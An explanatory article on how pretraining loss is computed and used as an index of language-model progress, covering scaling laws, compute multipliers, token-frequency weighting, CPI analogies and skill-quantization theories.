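# Pretraining Loss as a Capability Index Weighted by Token Frequency

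## What pretraining loss measures and how it came to track progress

Pretraining loss is a language model's average error when it predicts text one piece at a time. Developers minimise it during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and also use it to compare models and training methods. Pretraining produces a base model. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, then shapes how the base model reasons and acts, but pretraining loss does not measure the effects of this later stage.

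### From tokens to an average

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. A token is one occurrence of a word or part of a word, and its token type is the vocabulary entry it matches. A long book, for example, contains thousands of tokens of the type "the".

At each position in a text, the model uses the context, meaning everything before that position, to assign a probability to every token type in its vocabulary. The loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next, regardless of whether the model ranked that token first.

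*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the arithmetic with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a tokenizer splits it into four tokens, and a model gives them the following made-up probabilities. The byte counts include the space before each word.

| Token | Probability | −log₂ (bits) | −ln (nats) | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1/16 | 4 | 2.77 | 1 |
| really | 1/64 | 6 | 4.16 | 7 |
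| like | 1/2 | 1 | 0.69 | 5 |
| chocolate | 1/128 | 7 | 4.85 | 10 |
| Total | | 18 | 12.48 | 23 |

The loss is the total in natural-log units (nats) divided by the number of tokens: 12.48 / 4 = 3.12. Researchers also call this number cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity itself is e raised to the loss, here about 22.6, which means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of an even choice among 22 or 23 tokens. For a text of T tokens t₁ … t_T, the general formula is

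L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁).

Researchers compute pretraining loss on a test corpus, which they hold out of training so that a model cannot score well by memorising it.

The average per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. A tokenizer that cut "chocolate" in two could spread the same 18 bits over five tokens, and the average would fall from 4.5 bits to 3.6 with no better prediction. The usual remedy is to report bits per byte, which is the total divided by the length of the text in bytes, or 18 / 23 = 0.78 here. *Byte Language Models* (2026) calculates it from the loss L as (tokens / bytes) × (L / ln 2). *Parameter Golf* (2026) describes the same number as a compression rate. A coding program that used this model's probabilities could store the sentence in about 18 bits, compared with 184 bits for the plain text.

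Bits per byte depends slightly on the tokenizer, although many papers treat it as independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show this with untrained models that give every token type the same probability. In typical figures from *Parameter Golf*, a vocabulary of 1,024 types covers about 2.4 bytes per token. The untrained model's loss is 10 bits per token, or about 4.2 bits per byte. With 8,192 types, the figures are 3.7 bytes and 13 bits per token, or about 3.5 bits per byte, so the model with the larger vocabulary scores better even though neither has learned anything.

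The problem persists after training. Schaeffer and Koyejo also analysed 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents but with different tokenizers. Across four benchmarks, the correlation between bits per byte and benchmark score ranged from +0.02 to −0.30. A reliable measure would have a correlation near −1. Loss comparisons are therefore safest between models that share a tokenizer and a test corpus.

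### The scaling law

Loss became a measure of progress because researchers found it predictable. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that it falls along a power law as model size, dataset size and compute grow. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) gives their exponent for compute as about 0.050, which means that ten times the compute cuts the loss by roughly 11%.

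The form that most later work uses comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the final pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens.

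E is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove. A person who writes "I really like" may continue with "chocolate", "tea" or "jazz", and even a perfect predictor could only give each word its true probability. Hoffmann and colleagues identify E with the entropy of natural text. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, and all improvement comes from lowering them.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published figure and found that the first fit had stopped too early. Their new fit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The table applies these values to Gopher and Chinchilla, two DeepMind models that had the same compute budget. Chinchilla is smaller, and Hoffmann and colleagues trained it on far more text to test their law.

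| Model | N | D | E | A/N^α | B/D^β | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

The gap is 0.026, which is 1.3% of Gopher's loss and 14% of the reducible part of that loss. Small differences in loss can matter a good deal. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests, and by more than seven percentage points on the exam benchmark MMLU.

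The split depends on the fitted value of E, which nobody observes directly. The original constants put E at 1.6934, which would make about 12% of Chinchilla's loss reducible instead of 8%. The form of the law is also approximate. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two large grids of training runs and found average errors of about 0.8% for held-out runs inside the grids. If 8% of Chinchilla's loss is reducible, an error of that size would equal a tenth of the reducible loss. The errors grew where model size and data were badly out of balance, and adding an exponent that lets N and D interact removed much of this error.

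### Compute multipliers and effective compute

A fall of 0.026 in loss means little to most people, so researchers convert it into compute. They train models of several sizes with an older method and a newer one, record each model's training compute and final loss, and draw a curve for each method. Then they pick a loss that the newer method reaches, read off how much compute each method needs to reach it, and divide the older method's figure by the newer one's. The result, called the compute multiplier, is how many times as much training compute the older method needs to match the newer one.

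For example, *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) changed how a model encodes token positions and compared models with and without the change, at sizes from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. At the smallest size, the change lowered perplexity from 30.25 to 29.95, a drop of about 0.01 in loss, and the multiplier was about 1.07. At the largest size, the multiplier was 1.034, so the standard method would have needed 3.4% more compute to reach the same loss.

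Chinchilla's advantage looks larger in these terms. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, or about 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher. By the refitted law, a model with 47 billion parameters and 885 billion training tokens would reach the same loss of 2.00 with half as many operations. Dividing compute better between size and data therefore gives a multiplier of about 2 at this scale. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) puts the multiplier at 2 to 4 for the largest models of their time.

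Such a small gap in loss corresponds to so much compute because compute depends on a high power of the reducible loss, L − E. If the best loss at compute C follows L = E + K/C^γ, where K and γ are again fitted constants, then the compute needed for a given loss is (K/(L − E))^(1/γ). *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) uses this inversion. The refitted constants imply a γ of about 0.18, so the exponent 1/γ is more than five. This makes multipliers sensitive to small differences in loss, but also fragile, because the same exponent magnifies any error in E and any quirk of the test corpus that shifts the loss slightly.

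Effective compute is a training run's physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods relative to those of a reference date. A run of 10²⁴ operations with methods three times as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Ho and colleagues, who made the first large estimate of algorithmic progress from loss, built this idea into the scaling law. They replaced N with N·exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D with D·exp(β′(Y − Y₀)), where Y is the year, Y₀ is the reference year, and α′ and β′ are rates of improvement to estimate. Effective compute then grows by a factor of exp(α′ + β′) a year even if physical compute stays constant. Algorithmic progress in this sense is improvement in what a given amount of training compute achieves, though studies differ on whether to include better training data.

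The measured rate of progress can depend heavily on the choice of reference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) considers a hypothetical series of ever larger models of one modern design. Their multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, an older kind of network that gains less from scale, but stays constant when measured against the ordinary transformer, the network behind most current language models. Steady measured progress over an old method therefore doesn't imply any progress over the current one.

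### Why researchers like loss, and the trouble with an average

Loss has practical advantages as a measure of progress. It is easy to collect, because one pass over a million held-out tokens gives a million graded predictions, and nobody has to write questions or mark answers. It changes smoothly with scale, so researchers can use small runs to forecast the loss of large ones. It is also hard to saturate. A benchmark stops separating models once they all score near 100%, whereas models approach the minimum possible loss ever more slowly.

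The common objection among researchers that benchmark scaling is noisy and unreliable has weakened somewhat. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted a simple power law to the logarithm of accuracy on twelve benchmarks. It predicted accuracy for runs with up to 6.7 times the compute to within about two percentage points on average, though the error was nearer six on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Loss is still easier to forecast, and using it doesn't require deciding which tasks count.

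Pretraining loss is an average over tokens, so it gives each ability a weight, even if nobody chose the weights deliberately. In the four-token example, each token has a weight of one quarter, so "chocolate" counts no more than "I", whatever a reader might think of their importance. Over a whole test corpus, an ability counts in proportion to how often the text requires it. The validation set that *Byte Language Models* uses has 18,523 documents, drawn from web pages, books, Reddit, code, scientific papers, Wikipedia and other sources. The weights come from how often people write things and which of those writings end up in the corpus, rather than from a judgment about how much a correct step in a proof is worth compared with a correctly placed comma.

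One view is that loss is a sound general index of capability and that its weighting by token frequency hardly matters. Predicting varied text well draws on grammar, facts and reasoning, so a model whose loss keeps falling should improve broadly. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) fits a straight line between models' compression of text and their average benchmark scores. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, similarly proposes perplexity as a shared measure for developers.

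The opposing view is that loss gives too little weight to rare reasoning. If the hard steps of an argument make up a tiny fraction of tokens, a method could greatly improve predictions of those steps and barely change the average loss, while another method could show a large compute multiplier from slightly better guesses at common phrases. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) had a related concern, that a model's fit to one body of text may not extend to others, so they measured loss separately on 546 domains of English and code.

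## How averaging over a corpus weights different abilities

The weights inside pretraining loss follow from the arithmetic of an average. Sort the T tokens of a test corpus into classes, so that every token belongs to exactly one class. If class c has n(c) tokens, its frequency is f(c) = n(c)/T. Write L(c) for the mean loss on those tokens. Adding up the losses class by class gives

L = Σ f(c)·L(c).

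This holds for any model, any corpus and any way of sorting the tokens. The frequency f(c) is the class's implicit weight.

The easiest way to sort tokens is by type, meaning by vocabulary entry. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Kim (2025) writes the loss as an average of the losses on each type, weighted by how often the type occurs. A loss that treats all tokens equally therefore favours common types, as Shao (2025) points out in *Power-Law Decay Loss for Text Generation Finetuning*.

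Token types are a poor guide to abilities, though. The token "7" can be the last digit of an unfamiliar phone number, a figure copied from the line above, or the answer to a multiplication. These cases differ only in their context, so positions have to be sorted by context to sort them by ability. One class might hold every position where a good prediction requires arithmetic, and another every position where it requires closing a bracket. The formula stays the same, and f(c) becomes the frequency of class c's contexts in the corpus.

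A program can count how often each token type occurs, but contexts aren't labeled by the abilities needed to predict the next token. Many contexts also require several abilities at once. For example, predicting the word after "therefore" may require both grammar and logic. Sorting by ability thus involves judgment, and researchers often use a rough substitute, such as the kind of document a token comes from.

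### What people write and what people buy

A consumer price index has the same form: it averages the price changes of many goods, weighting each by its share of household spending. The International Monetary Fund's guidance chapter *Expenditure Weights and Their Sources* explains that this share determines how much a good's price moves the whole index. If households spend 7% of their budgets on energy, energy gets 7% of the weight, no matter how badly they would miss it. The mix of text people write similarly sets the weights in pretraining loss.

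Household spending is some evidence of value, because a household that pays for one thing gives up another. Token counts are weaker evidence, because an extra page of marketing text costs very little to produce. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) used an automatic labeller to compare collections of German text. In the German part of FineWeb2, a large corpus of filtered web pages, documents dominated by marketing held 143.7 billion of 381.5 billion tokens, while academic research documents held 22.3 billion. A loss averaged over this corpus would give the marketing documents more than six times the weight of the research documents.

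Idahl and colleagues also built a corpus from the websites of German universities, where research documents account for 83% of the web-page tokens. The labeller marked only 13% of the university web pages as showing signs of reasoning, compared with 17% in FineWeb2. Choosing more academic text may therefore not give more weight to reasoning. These figures are rough, since each label covers a whole document and nobody checked the labels on the university corpus against human judgments.

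Some corpus builders adjust the weights deliberately. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) assembled *The Pile* from 22 sources of English text and repeated the ones they considered best. They included Wikipedia three times, which raised its share from 0.8% to 1.5% of the bytes. They chose these weights to produce good training text, so the weights may not be suitable for measuring capability.

Statistics agencies have long had to choose an index's weights to suit its purpose. The IMF's *Introduction, Overview, and Basic Steps for CPI Development* notes that an index used to adjust pensions could reasonably use weights based only on pensioners' spending. An index meant to track reasoning would likewise need different weights from one meant to track how well models compress the web.

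### Shares of tokens, loss and improvement

People who say that a kind of text "makes up 5% of the loss" may mean any of three quantities:

- its share of tokens, f(c);
- its share of loss, f(c)·L(c)/L;
- its share of an improvement, f(c)·ΔL(c)/ΔL, where ΔL(c) is the fall in the class's own loss and ΔL is the fall in the average.

Suppose that 5% of tokens are hard, with a mean loss of 6 nats, and that the mean loss over the whole corpus is 2 nats. The hard tokens contribute 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 nats, which is 15% of the average. The other 95% of tokens have a mean loss of about 1.79 nats and contribute the remaining 1.7 nats. Rare tokens are often hard to predict, so their share of the loss can be much larger than their share of the corpus.

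A type of text's share of the loss can differ from its share of the improvement. No model can reduce the high loss on a list of random phone numbers, so the list would add a good deal to the total loss but nothing to the improvement. A component can also account for a larger share of a change than its weight, as energy did in an example from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Relative Importance and Weight Information for the Consumer Price Indexes*. Energy made up 7.1% of the US basket in October 2016. Over the next year energy prices rose by 6.4% and the whole index by 2.0%, so energy accounted for 22.3% of the rise, about three times its weight.

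Gao and colleagues measured the loss of several GPT-3 models, from the small "ada" to the large "davinci", on each of their 22 sources. Their published results are enough to calculate all three shares for real text. The table weights each source's bits per byte by its share of the corpus.

| Source | Share of bytes | Share of ada's loss | Share of the fall from ada to davinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 18.1% | 17.8% | 16.0% |
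| Code from GitHub | 7.6% | 7.1% | 9.8% |
| Mathematics problems | 1.2% | 3.1% | 1.5% |

Relative to their share of the corpus, the mathematics problems account for two and a half times as much of the loss but barely more of the improvement. Their loss fell by only 13% between the two models, compared with about a quarter for the whole corpus, probably partly because the problems contain arbitrary numbers that a larger model cannot predict either. Code accounts for less than its share of the loss but more than its share of the improvement.

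Researchers can apply the same accounting to a few words. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares pairs of nearly identical prompts and calculates the fraction of the difference in perplexity that comes from the pivotal tokens, the few that should matter. A value of 1 means that these tokens account for the whole difference. For estimates of algorithmic progress, the share of improvement is the relevant one, because researchers infer progress from a change in loss.

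### A worked example with two kinds of text

Suppose a test corpus contains only common text and reasoning text, and that 1% of its tokens are reasoning. Let C be training compute, measured in multiples of some reference run. With the old method, the reducible loss is 1.0·C^(−0.1) nats on common tokens and 1.5·C^(−0.1) on reasoning tokens. The reducible part of the average is then

0.99 × 1.0·C^(−0.1) + 0.01 × 1.5·C^(−0.1) = 1.005·C^(−0.1).

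The irreducible loss is the same for every method, so it cancels when researchers compare two methods at equal loss.

Suppose a new method lowers loss on common text as much as tripling the compute would, but doesn't change loss on reasoning text. At C = 1, the reducible loss on common tokens falls from 1.0 to 3^(−0.1), or 0.896. The average falls to 0.99 × 0.896 + 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.902. The old method would need C = (1.005/0.902)^10 = 2.95 to reach the same average, so the measured compute multiplier is almost the full 3.

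Suppose instead that the method is worth three times the compute on reasoning text alone. The loss on reasoning tokens falls from 1.5 to 1.344, but the average loss falls only from 1.005 to 1.0034. The old method could match that average with C = (1.005/1.0034)^10, or about 1.02. The threefold gain in reasoning therefore appears as a gain of 2%, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise.

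The results depend heavily on how much reasoning the test corpus contains:

| Reasoning tokens in the corpus | Measured multiplier, 3x gain on common text only | Measured multiplier, 3x gain on reasoning only |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.95 | 1.02 |
| 10% | 2.54 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 1.53 | 1.91 |

In the last row each kind of text has half the tokens, yet the reasoning gain produces the larger multiplier. Reasoning tokens have more reducible loss each, so they supply 60% of the total. When all classes share the same exponent, as here, a simple approximation covers every case in the table. If a method is worth m(c) times the compute on class c, and s(c) is that class's share of the reducible loss, then

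measured multiplier ≈ Π m(c)^s(c).

This is a geometric mean of the gains on each class, weighted by reducible loss. In the 1% corpus, reasoning has about 1.5% of the reducible loss, so a threefold gain on reasoning contributes a multiplier of 3^0.015, or about 1.02. The exponent of 0.1 hardly matters here. With 0.18, roughly the value that the refitted Chinchilla constants imply, the multiplier would still be 1.015.

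The 1% corpus also limits how much progress in reasoning can raise the measured multiplier. A method that removed all the reducible loss on reasoning tokens would have a multiplier of only 1.16. A method worth 3x on common text would still have a multiplier of 2.89 if it set reasoning back by a factor of three. Kim observed a milder tradeoff of this kind in real training runs, where a larger vocabulary lowered the average loss but raised it on the rarest words.

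The weighting doesn't matter for a method that helps all classes of text equally. If the new method with compute C matches the old one with 3C on every class, the measured multiplier is exactly 3 under any weights. The weighting distorts an estimate only to the extent that a method helps some classes more than others, and the size of that difference is an empirical question.

The example also assumes that the classes improve independently, which is close to the assumption behind theories in which models learn separate skills in order of frequency. Real models share many parameters across predictions, so a gain on one class will often carry over to others. If a method with a 3x multiplier on reasoning also had a 1.5x multiplier on common text, the measured multiplier would be about 1.5 instead of 1.02. This transfer reduces the bias, although nearly all of the measured gain would then come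 from the common text. A multiplier from common text is also less misleading if better grammar and broader knowledge improve reasoning.

### Averaging per token, byte, document or domain

Some other ways of averaging losses change the weights a great deal. Suppose a corpus contains nine forum posts and one mathematical proof. Each post has 400 tokens of 4 bytes each, and a model's loss on the posts is 3 nats per token. The proof has 2,400 tokens of 2 bytes each, because the tokenizer cuts its symbols into small pieces, and the model's loss on it is 1.5 nats per token.

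| Unit of the average | Weight of the posts | Weight of the proof | Proof's share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| Byte | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Document | 90% | 10% | 5% |
| Domain | 50% | 50% | 33% |

Measuring text in bytes instead of tokens lowers the proof's weight from 40% to 25% but leaves its share of the loss unchanged, because both averages divide the same total loss by different constants. If two models share a tokenizer, loss per token and bits per byte therefore give the same compute multiplier. The choice of unit does matter when deciding how much of each kind of text to collect. Gao and colleagues found that code, mathematics problems and papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, had some of the fewest bytes per token, so code would contain more tokens than the same number of bytes of ordinary prose.

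Averaging by document changes the result because a short post then counts as much as a book. In the corpus of Gao and colleagues, one large collection of books has 12% of the bytes but about 0.1% of the documents, while Wikipedia has 1.5% of the bytes and about 8% of the documents. The gap is smaller but still large in the university corpus of Idahl and colleagues, where PDFs make up 9% of the documents and 27% of the tokens.

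Economists call this a choice between "plutocratic" and "democratic" weights. An ordinary price index is plutocratic, because households that spend more have more influence on it. A democratic index counts every household equally. According to the IMF chapter, plutocratic weights are more suitable for a general measure of inflation, and equal weights are better for studying what particular groups experience.

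The two kinds of index differ only if big spenders face different price changes from everyone else. *On Plutocratic and Democratic CPIs* expresses the gap as a measure of income inequality multiplied by a covariance that involves price changes. Loss has a simpler version of this relation. If n is the length of a document in tokens and ℓ is its mean loss per token, then

average per token = average per document + Cov(n, ℓ)/mean(n).

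In the example, the average loss is 2.85 nats per document but 2.40 per token, because the long document is easier to predict. This may be common, since a long document gives the model more context for its later tokens. Magnusson and colleagues saw signs of this on fringe internet forums, where short posts had high perplexity and long concatenated threads had low perplexity.

Averaging by domain raises the weight of rare kinds of text the most. With equal weights for all 22 sources in Gao and colleagues' corpus, the mathematics problems would go from 1.2% of the average to 4.5%. But the weights then depend on how the domains are divided, because splitting a domain in two doubles its influence. Magnusson and colleagues count each of 100 programming languages as a separate domain, which gives code much more influence on an equal-weighted average than it would have as a single domain.

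The weighting also depends on whether researchers average the losses or the perplexities. In one test by Magnusson and colleagues, a model trained only on filtered web text had a perplexity of 391,171 on LaTeX papers, one of seven domains in the test set. If its perplexity on each of the other six had been 15, the mean perplexity would have been about 55,900, nearly all of it from the LaTeX papers. Averaging the seven losses and converting the result back to perplexity would have given 64.

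### Why a unit of loss is not a unit of capability

Even with better weights, we would not know how much a given fall in loss matters. Cutting the loss on a token by 0.69 nats always doubles the probability the model assigns to it, but the practical value of that doubling depends heavily on the starting probability.

Suppose a model must produce all 20 decisive tokens in an argument correctly. If it gives each one an independent probability of 0.90, it completes the argument 12% of the time. At 0.95, it succeeds 36% of the time. This improvement lowers the loss per decisive token by only 0.054 nats, and if such tokens make up 1% of the corpus, it lowers the average loss by about 0.0005 nats. Raising each probability from 0.01 to 0.02 would lower the loss almost 13 times as much, yet the model would still almost never complete the argument.

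Differences in loss can also reflect things that have little to do with ability. The web-trained model with a perplexity of 391,171 on LaTeX papers had a perplexity of 14 on a second, overlapping collection of academic papers. The two collections differed mainly in how the collectors had processed the text. Magnusson and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a model that fits a domain better is also better at the skills people in that domain value.

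Two models with nearly the same average loss can differ in what they do well. *SuperBPE* (2025) compares two models with 8 billion parameters, one of which uses a tokenizer whose tokens can span several words. That model had slightly higher bits per byte but did better on a wide range of tasks. It made fewer predictions with very high loss and fewer with very low loss, the latter partly because its tokenizer merges fixed expressions whose later words are easy to guess. Bits per byte depends partly on the tokenizer, so the comparison can't establish which model predicted text better overall, but it does show that a model with slightly lower average loss can perform worse on tasks.

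## Theories of skills learned in order of frequency

In the earlier two-class example, the reducible loss on common text and on reasoning text fell at the same rate, so common text kept the same share of the total at every scale. Real networks may instead learn common skills first and rarer ones later, in which case the kind of text responsible for each further fall in loss would change as models improve.

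### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, or "quanta", and that a network either has a given piece or lacks it. A quantum can be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Networks learn the skills that reduce loss most before the others, and the frequencies of the skills follow a power law. If k is a skill's rank, counting from the most common, a randomly chosen prediction requires skill k with probability

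p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1).

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that each prediction requires exactly one skill, and that the mean loss on such predictions is b before the network learns the skill and a afterwards. The loss of a network with the first n skills is then

L_n = a·Σ_{k≤n} p_k + b·Σ_{k>n} p_k = a + (b − a)·Σ_{k>n} p_k.

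The last sum is the share of predictions that require a skill the network still lacks. Replacing it with an integral gives roughly n^−α / (α·ζ(α+1)), so the reducible loss, L_n − a, falls in proportion to n^−α. The average follows a smooth power law even though the network learns each skill all at once.

With α = 0.5, learning ten times as many skills divides the reducible loss by about 3.2 (10^0.5). The next skill to learn is then about 32 (10^1.5) times rarer than the next skill was before.

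| Skills learned | Frequency of the last skill learned | Reducible loss left, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 83 | 24% |
| 100 | 1 in 2,600 | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 83,000 | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2.6 million | 0.8% |

Michaud and colleagues then relate the number of skills learned, n, to model size and data. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and the scaling exponent for parameters is α. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, the exponent for data is α/(α+1), which is smaller because each new skill appears in less of the text. With α = 0.5, learning ten times as many skills would take ten times the parameters but about 32 times the data.

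The derivation makes three strong assumptions: every skill reduces loss by the same amount each time a prediction requires it, skills don't depend on one another, and frequency alone sets the order of learning. The first assumption matters least. Michaud and colleagues also tried a version where the loss before a skill is learned is −ln p_k, which is higher for rarer skills, and found nearly the same power law with a logarithmic correction. In that version, a skill 1,000 times rarer than another reduces loss by about 7 nats more per use, which hardly offsets the difference in frequency.

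### Tests on parity tasks and language models

To check the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 subtasks with known frequencies, using α = 0.4. Each input had 500 control bits, which picked the subtask, and 100 task bits. Each subtask used its own three task bits, and the correct answer was whether the number of ones among them was odd or even. A small network had to learn which bits mattered.

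The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped suddenly. The drops came roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly. But a subtask that was ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn, rather than the ten times the theory predicts. The exponent for training steps was therefore about 0.45, well above the predicted 0.29.

This experiment shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law when the data have the right structure, but it is much less certain that language has that structure. Michaud and colleagues looked for skills in a small language model by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how the loss on each would change the model's parameters. The group sizes fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, whereas the measured scaling law implied −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. When they applied the method to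 the parity data, where the true slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1, so the agreement on language is weak evidence. They also found that loss on most individual tokens falls at several model sizes rather than just one. Either most predictions draw on many skills, or learning is gradual and discrete skills are only a useful simplification.

The quantization model also doesn't match the measured exponents. Given the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 for parameters, it predicts an exponent of 0.258 for data, but the refitted value is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps too. The paper's alternative "Domino" model, in which a network finishes learning one skill before starting the next, gives equal exponents for parameters and steps, which is closer to the published results. Both models fail if skill frequencies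 follow the plain Zipf law, p_k ∝ 1/k, because they then give an exponent of zero for parameters.

### Revisions and rival theories

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) keep the discrete skills but allow them to build on one another. They use an approximation of gradient descent, the usual training method, to derive that the time to learn a skill is proportional to κ/p. Here p is the skill's frequency, and κ measures how hard the skill is to learn given what the network can already do. For example, x⁸ may be hard to learn directly but easy once the network can square numbers. A skill ten times rarer than another can still be learned first if its κ is more than ten times smaller.

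They tested this on a new set of parity tasks. With 64 independent tasks of equal difficulty, the network generally learned more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. In another set, some tasks used the answers to others as components. The network learned the components first when the composite tasks were only slightly more common than their components, but it learned most of the composite tasks directly when they were five times as common. The mix of training data can therefore affect both when and how a network learns a skill.

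Other work supports parts of the theory. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, analyse a toy model that predicts each token from the one before it. When token frequencies follow a power law and the model's width is limited, its scaling curves closely match experiments on two text collections. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a law based on this view of skills to models trained on repeated passes over small datasets. It predicted loss better than the Chinchilla law or an earlier law based on quanta, mainly because it lets model size and data interact. By contrast, the model of Michaud and colleagues assumes that each resource limits the number of skills separately, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

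However, a power law in loss isn't by itself evidence that networks learn skills in order of frequency. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds similar power laws in networks that predict random walks on graphs, even when the data contain no power laws. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu attributes part of the loss to interference between features, which occurs because a network has to represent many more features than its width can keep apart.

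*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed rival theory, which explains the fall in loss by context length instead of skill frequency. Words far apart in a text are only weakly correlated, and a model needs a lot of data to detect weak correlations through the noise. With P training tokens, it can use context up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)), where β describes how fast correlations fade with distance. If γ describes how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the context grows, the reducible loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)). Cagnetta and colleagues measured both constants on children's stories and Wikipedia articles, and the formula matched the loss curves of models trained on each, with no constants left to fit. On this account, late improvements come from using more distant context,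 which may or may not involve rare skills.

### What learning by frequency implies for the index

If the quantization model is roughly right, it strengthens the critics' case about weights. With α = 0.5, the thousandth skill is relevant to one prediction in 83,000. Even if learning it saves 5 nats on each of those predictions, the average loss falls by only 0.00006 nats. A network could lose about 32 skills of around the thousandth rank, gain the hundredth, and have the same average loss.

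Defenders of loss as a capability index can use the same equations. A network that has learned the first thousand skills has no reducible loss left on the predictions that require them, so any further reduction in loss must come from rarer skills, even though common text still makes up a large share of the tokens.

The defence is stronger if all networks learn skills in the same order. Two networks with the same loss would then have the same skills, and a lower loss would always mean more skills. The weights would distort the size of each step but not the ranking of networks. The main dispute is therefore whether the order is fixed. Minniti and colleagues' results suggest that it isn't, because κ depends on what a network already knows and the training data can change the path its learning takes. A new method that made some skills easier to learn than others would also alter the order, so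 networks with the same loss might have different skills. However, Minniti and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect transfer, since learning a common component makes the rare skills built on it easier to learn.

### The argument that the last bits matter most

Gwern Branwen made a well-known version of the defence in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. The essay describes how a model's loss falls during training, starting at 8 bits per character for random guessing. Learning the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers the loss to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. Each further step is harder and lowers the loss by less.

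Branwen's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that guesses randomly between "he" and "she" has one extra bit of loss at the pronoun. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, this adds only 0.014 bits per character, but any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Later errors, such as calling a character dead ten sentences after describing them as alive, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

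Branwen estimates that people can predict text at about 0.7 bits per character and that the remaining gap is more than 0.4 bits. Closing it would require common sense, logic, and an understanding of cause and effect and of what other people are thinking. Branwen therefore calls the final few bits "the most valuable bits". The essay compares them to decisions in life. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or climb stairs, and people differ mostly in rare choices, where one bad decision out of millions can put someone in prison.

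Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, reaches a similar conclusion in *Some intuitions about large language models* by treating the overall loss as a weighted sum over a huge number of tasks. For illustration, he gives tasks such as grammar, sentiment and mathematics equal, tiny weights. When a model's loss falls from 4 to 3, Wei suggests, its grammar may already be perfect, while its mathematics improves a great deal. The point about grammar doesn't depend on equal weights, because a task the model has already mastered can't contribute to further improvement, however large its weight.

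According to both arguments, loss is informative even though important abilities can have a tiny effect on the average, because at low loss there is little else left to improve. This is persuasive for a model that predicts every kind of text as well as humans do, but less so for a model on the way there, which can lower its loss in many ways that don't involve reasoning. Branwen raises this doubt too, suggesting that a model might keep absorbing "more and more literal data and facts" without learning to think more abstractly. Both arguments therefore depend on what makes up the remaining reducible loss.

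### Rare text is not always valuable

Wei distinguishes tokens that are hard to guess from tokens that are hard to compute. Nobody could work out the next word of "Jason Wei's favorite color is", whereas the answer to a long arithmetic problem follows from the question. Both tokens may have a high loss. If the favorite color appears nowhere else, its loss is irreducible. But if a few web pages in the training corpus mention it, a larger model can memorise it, and the loss falls just as it would if the model had become better at arithmetic.

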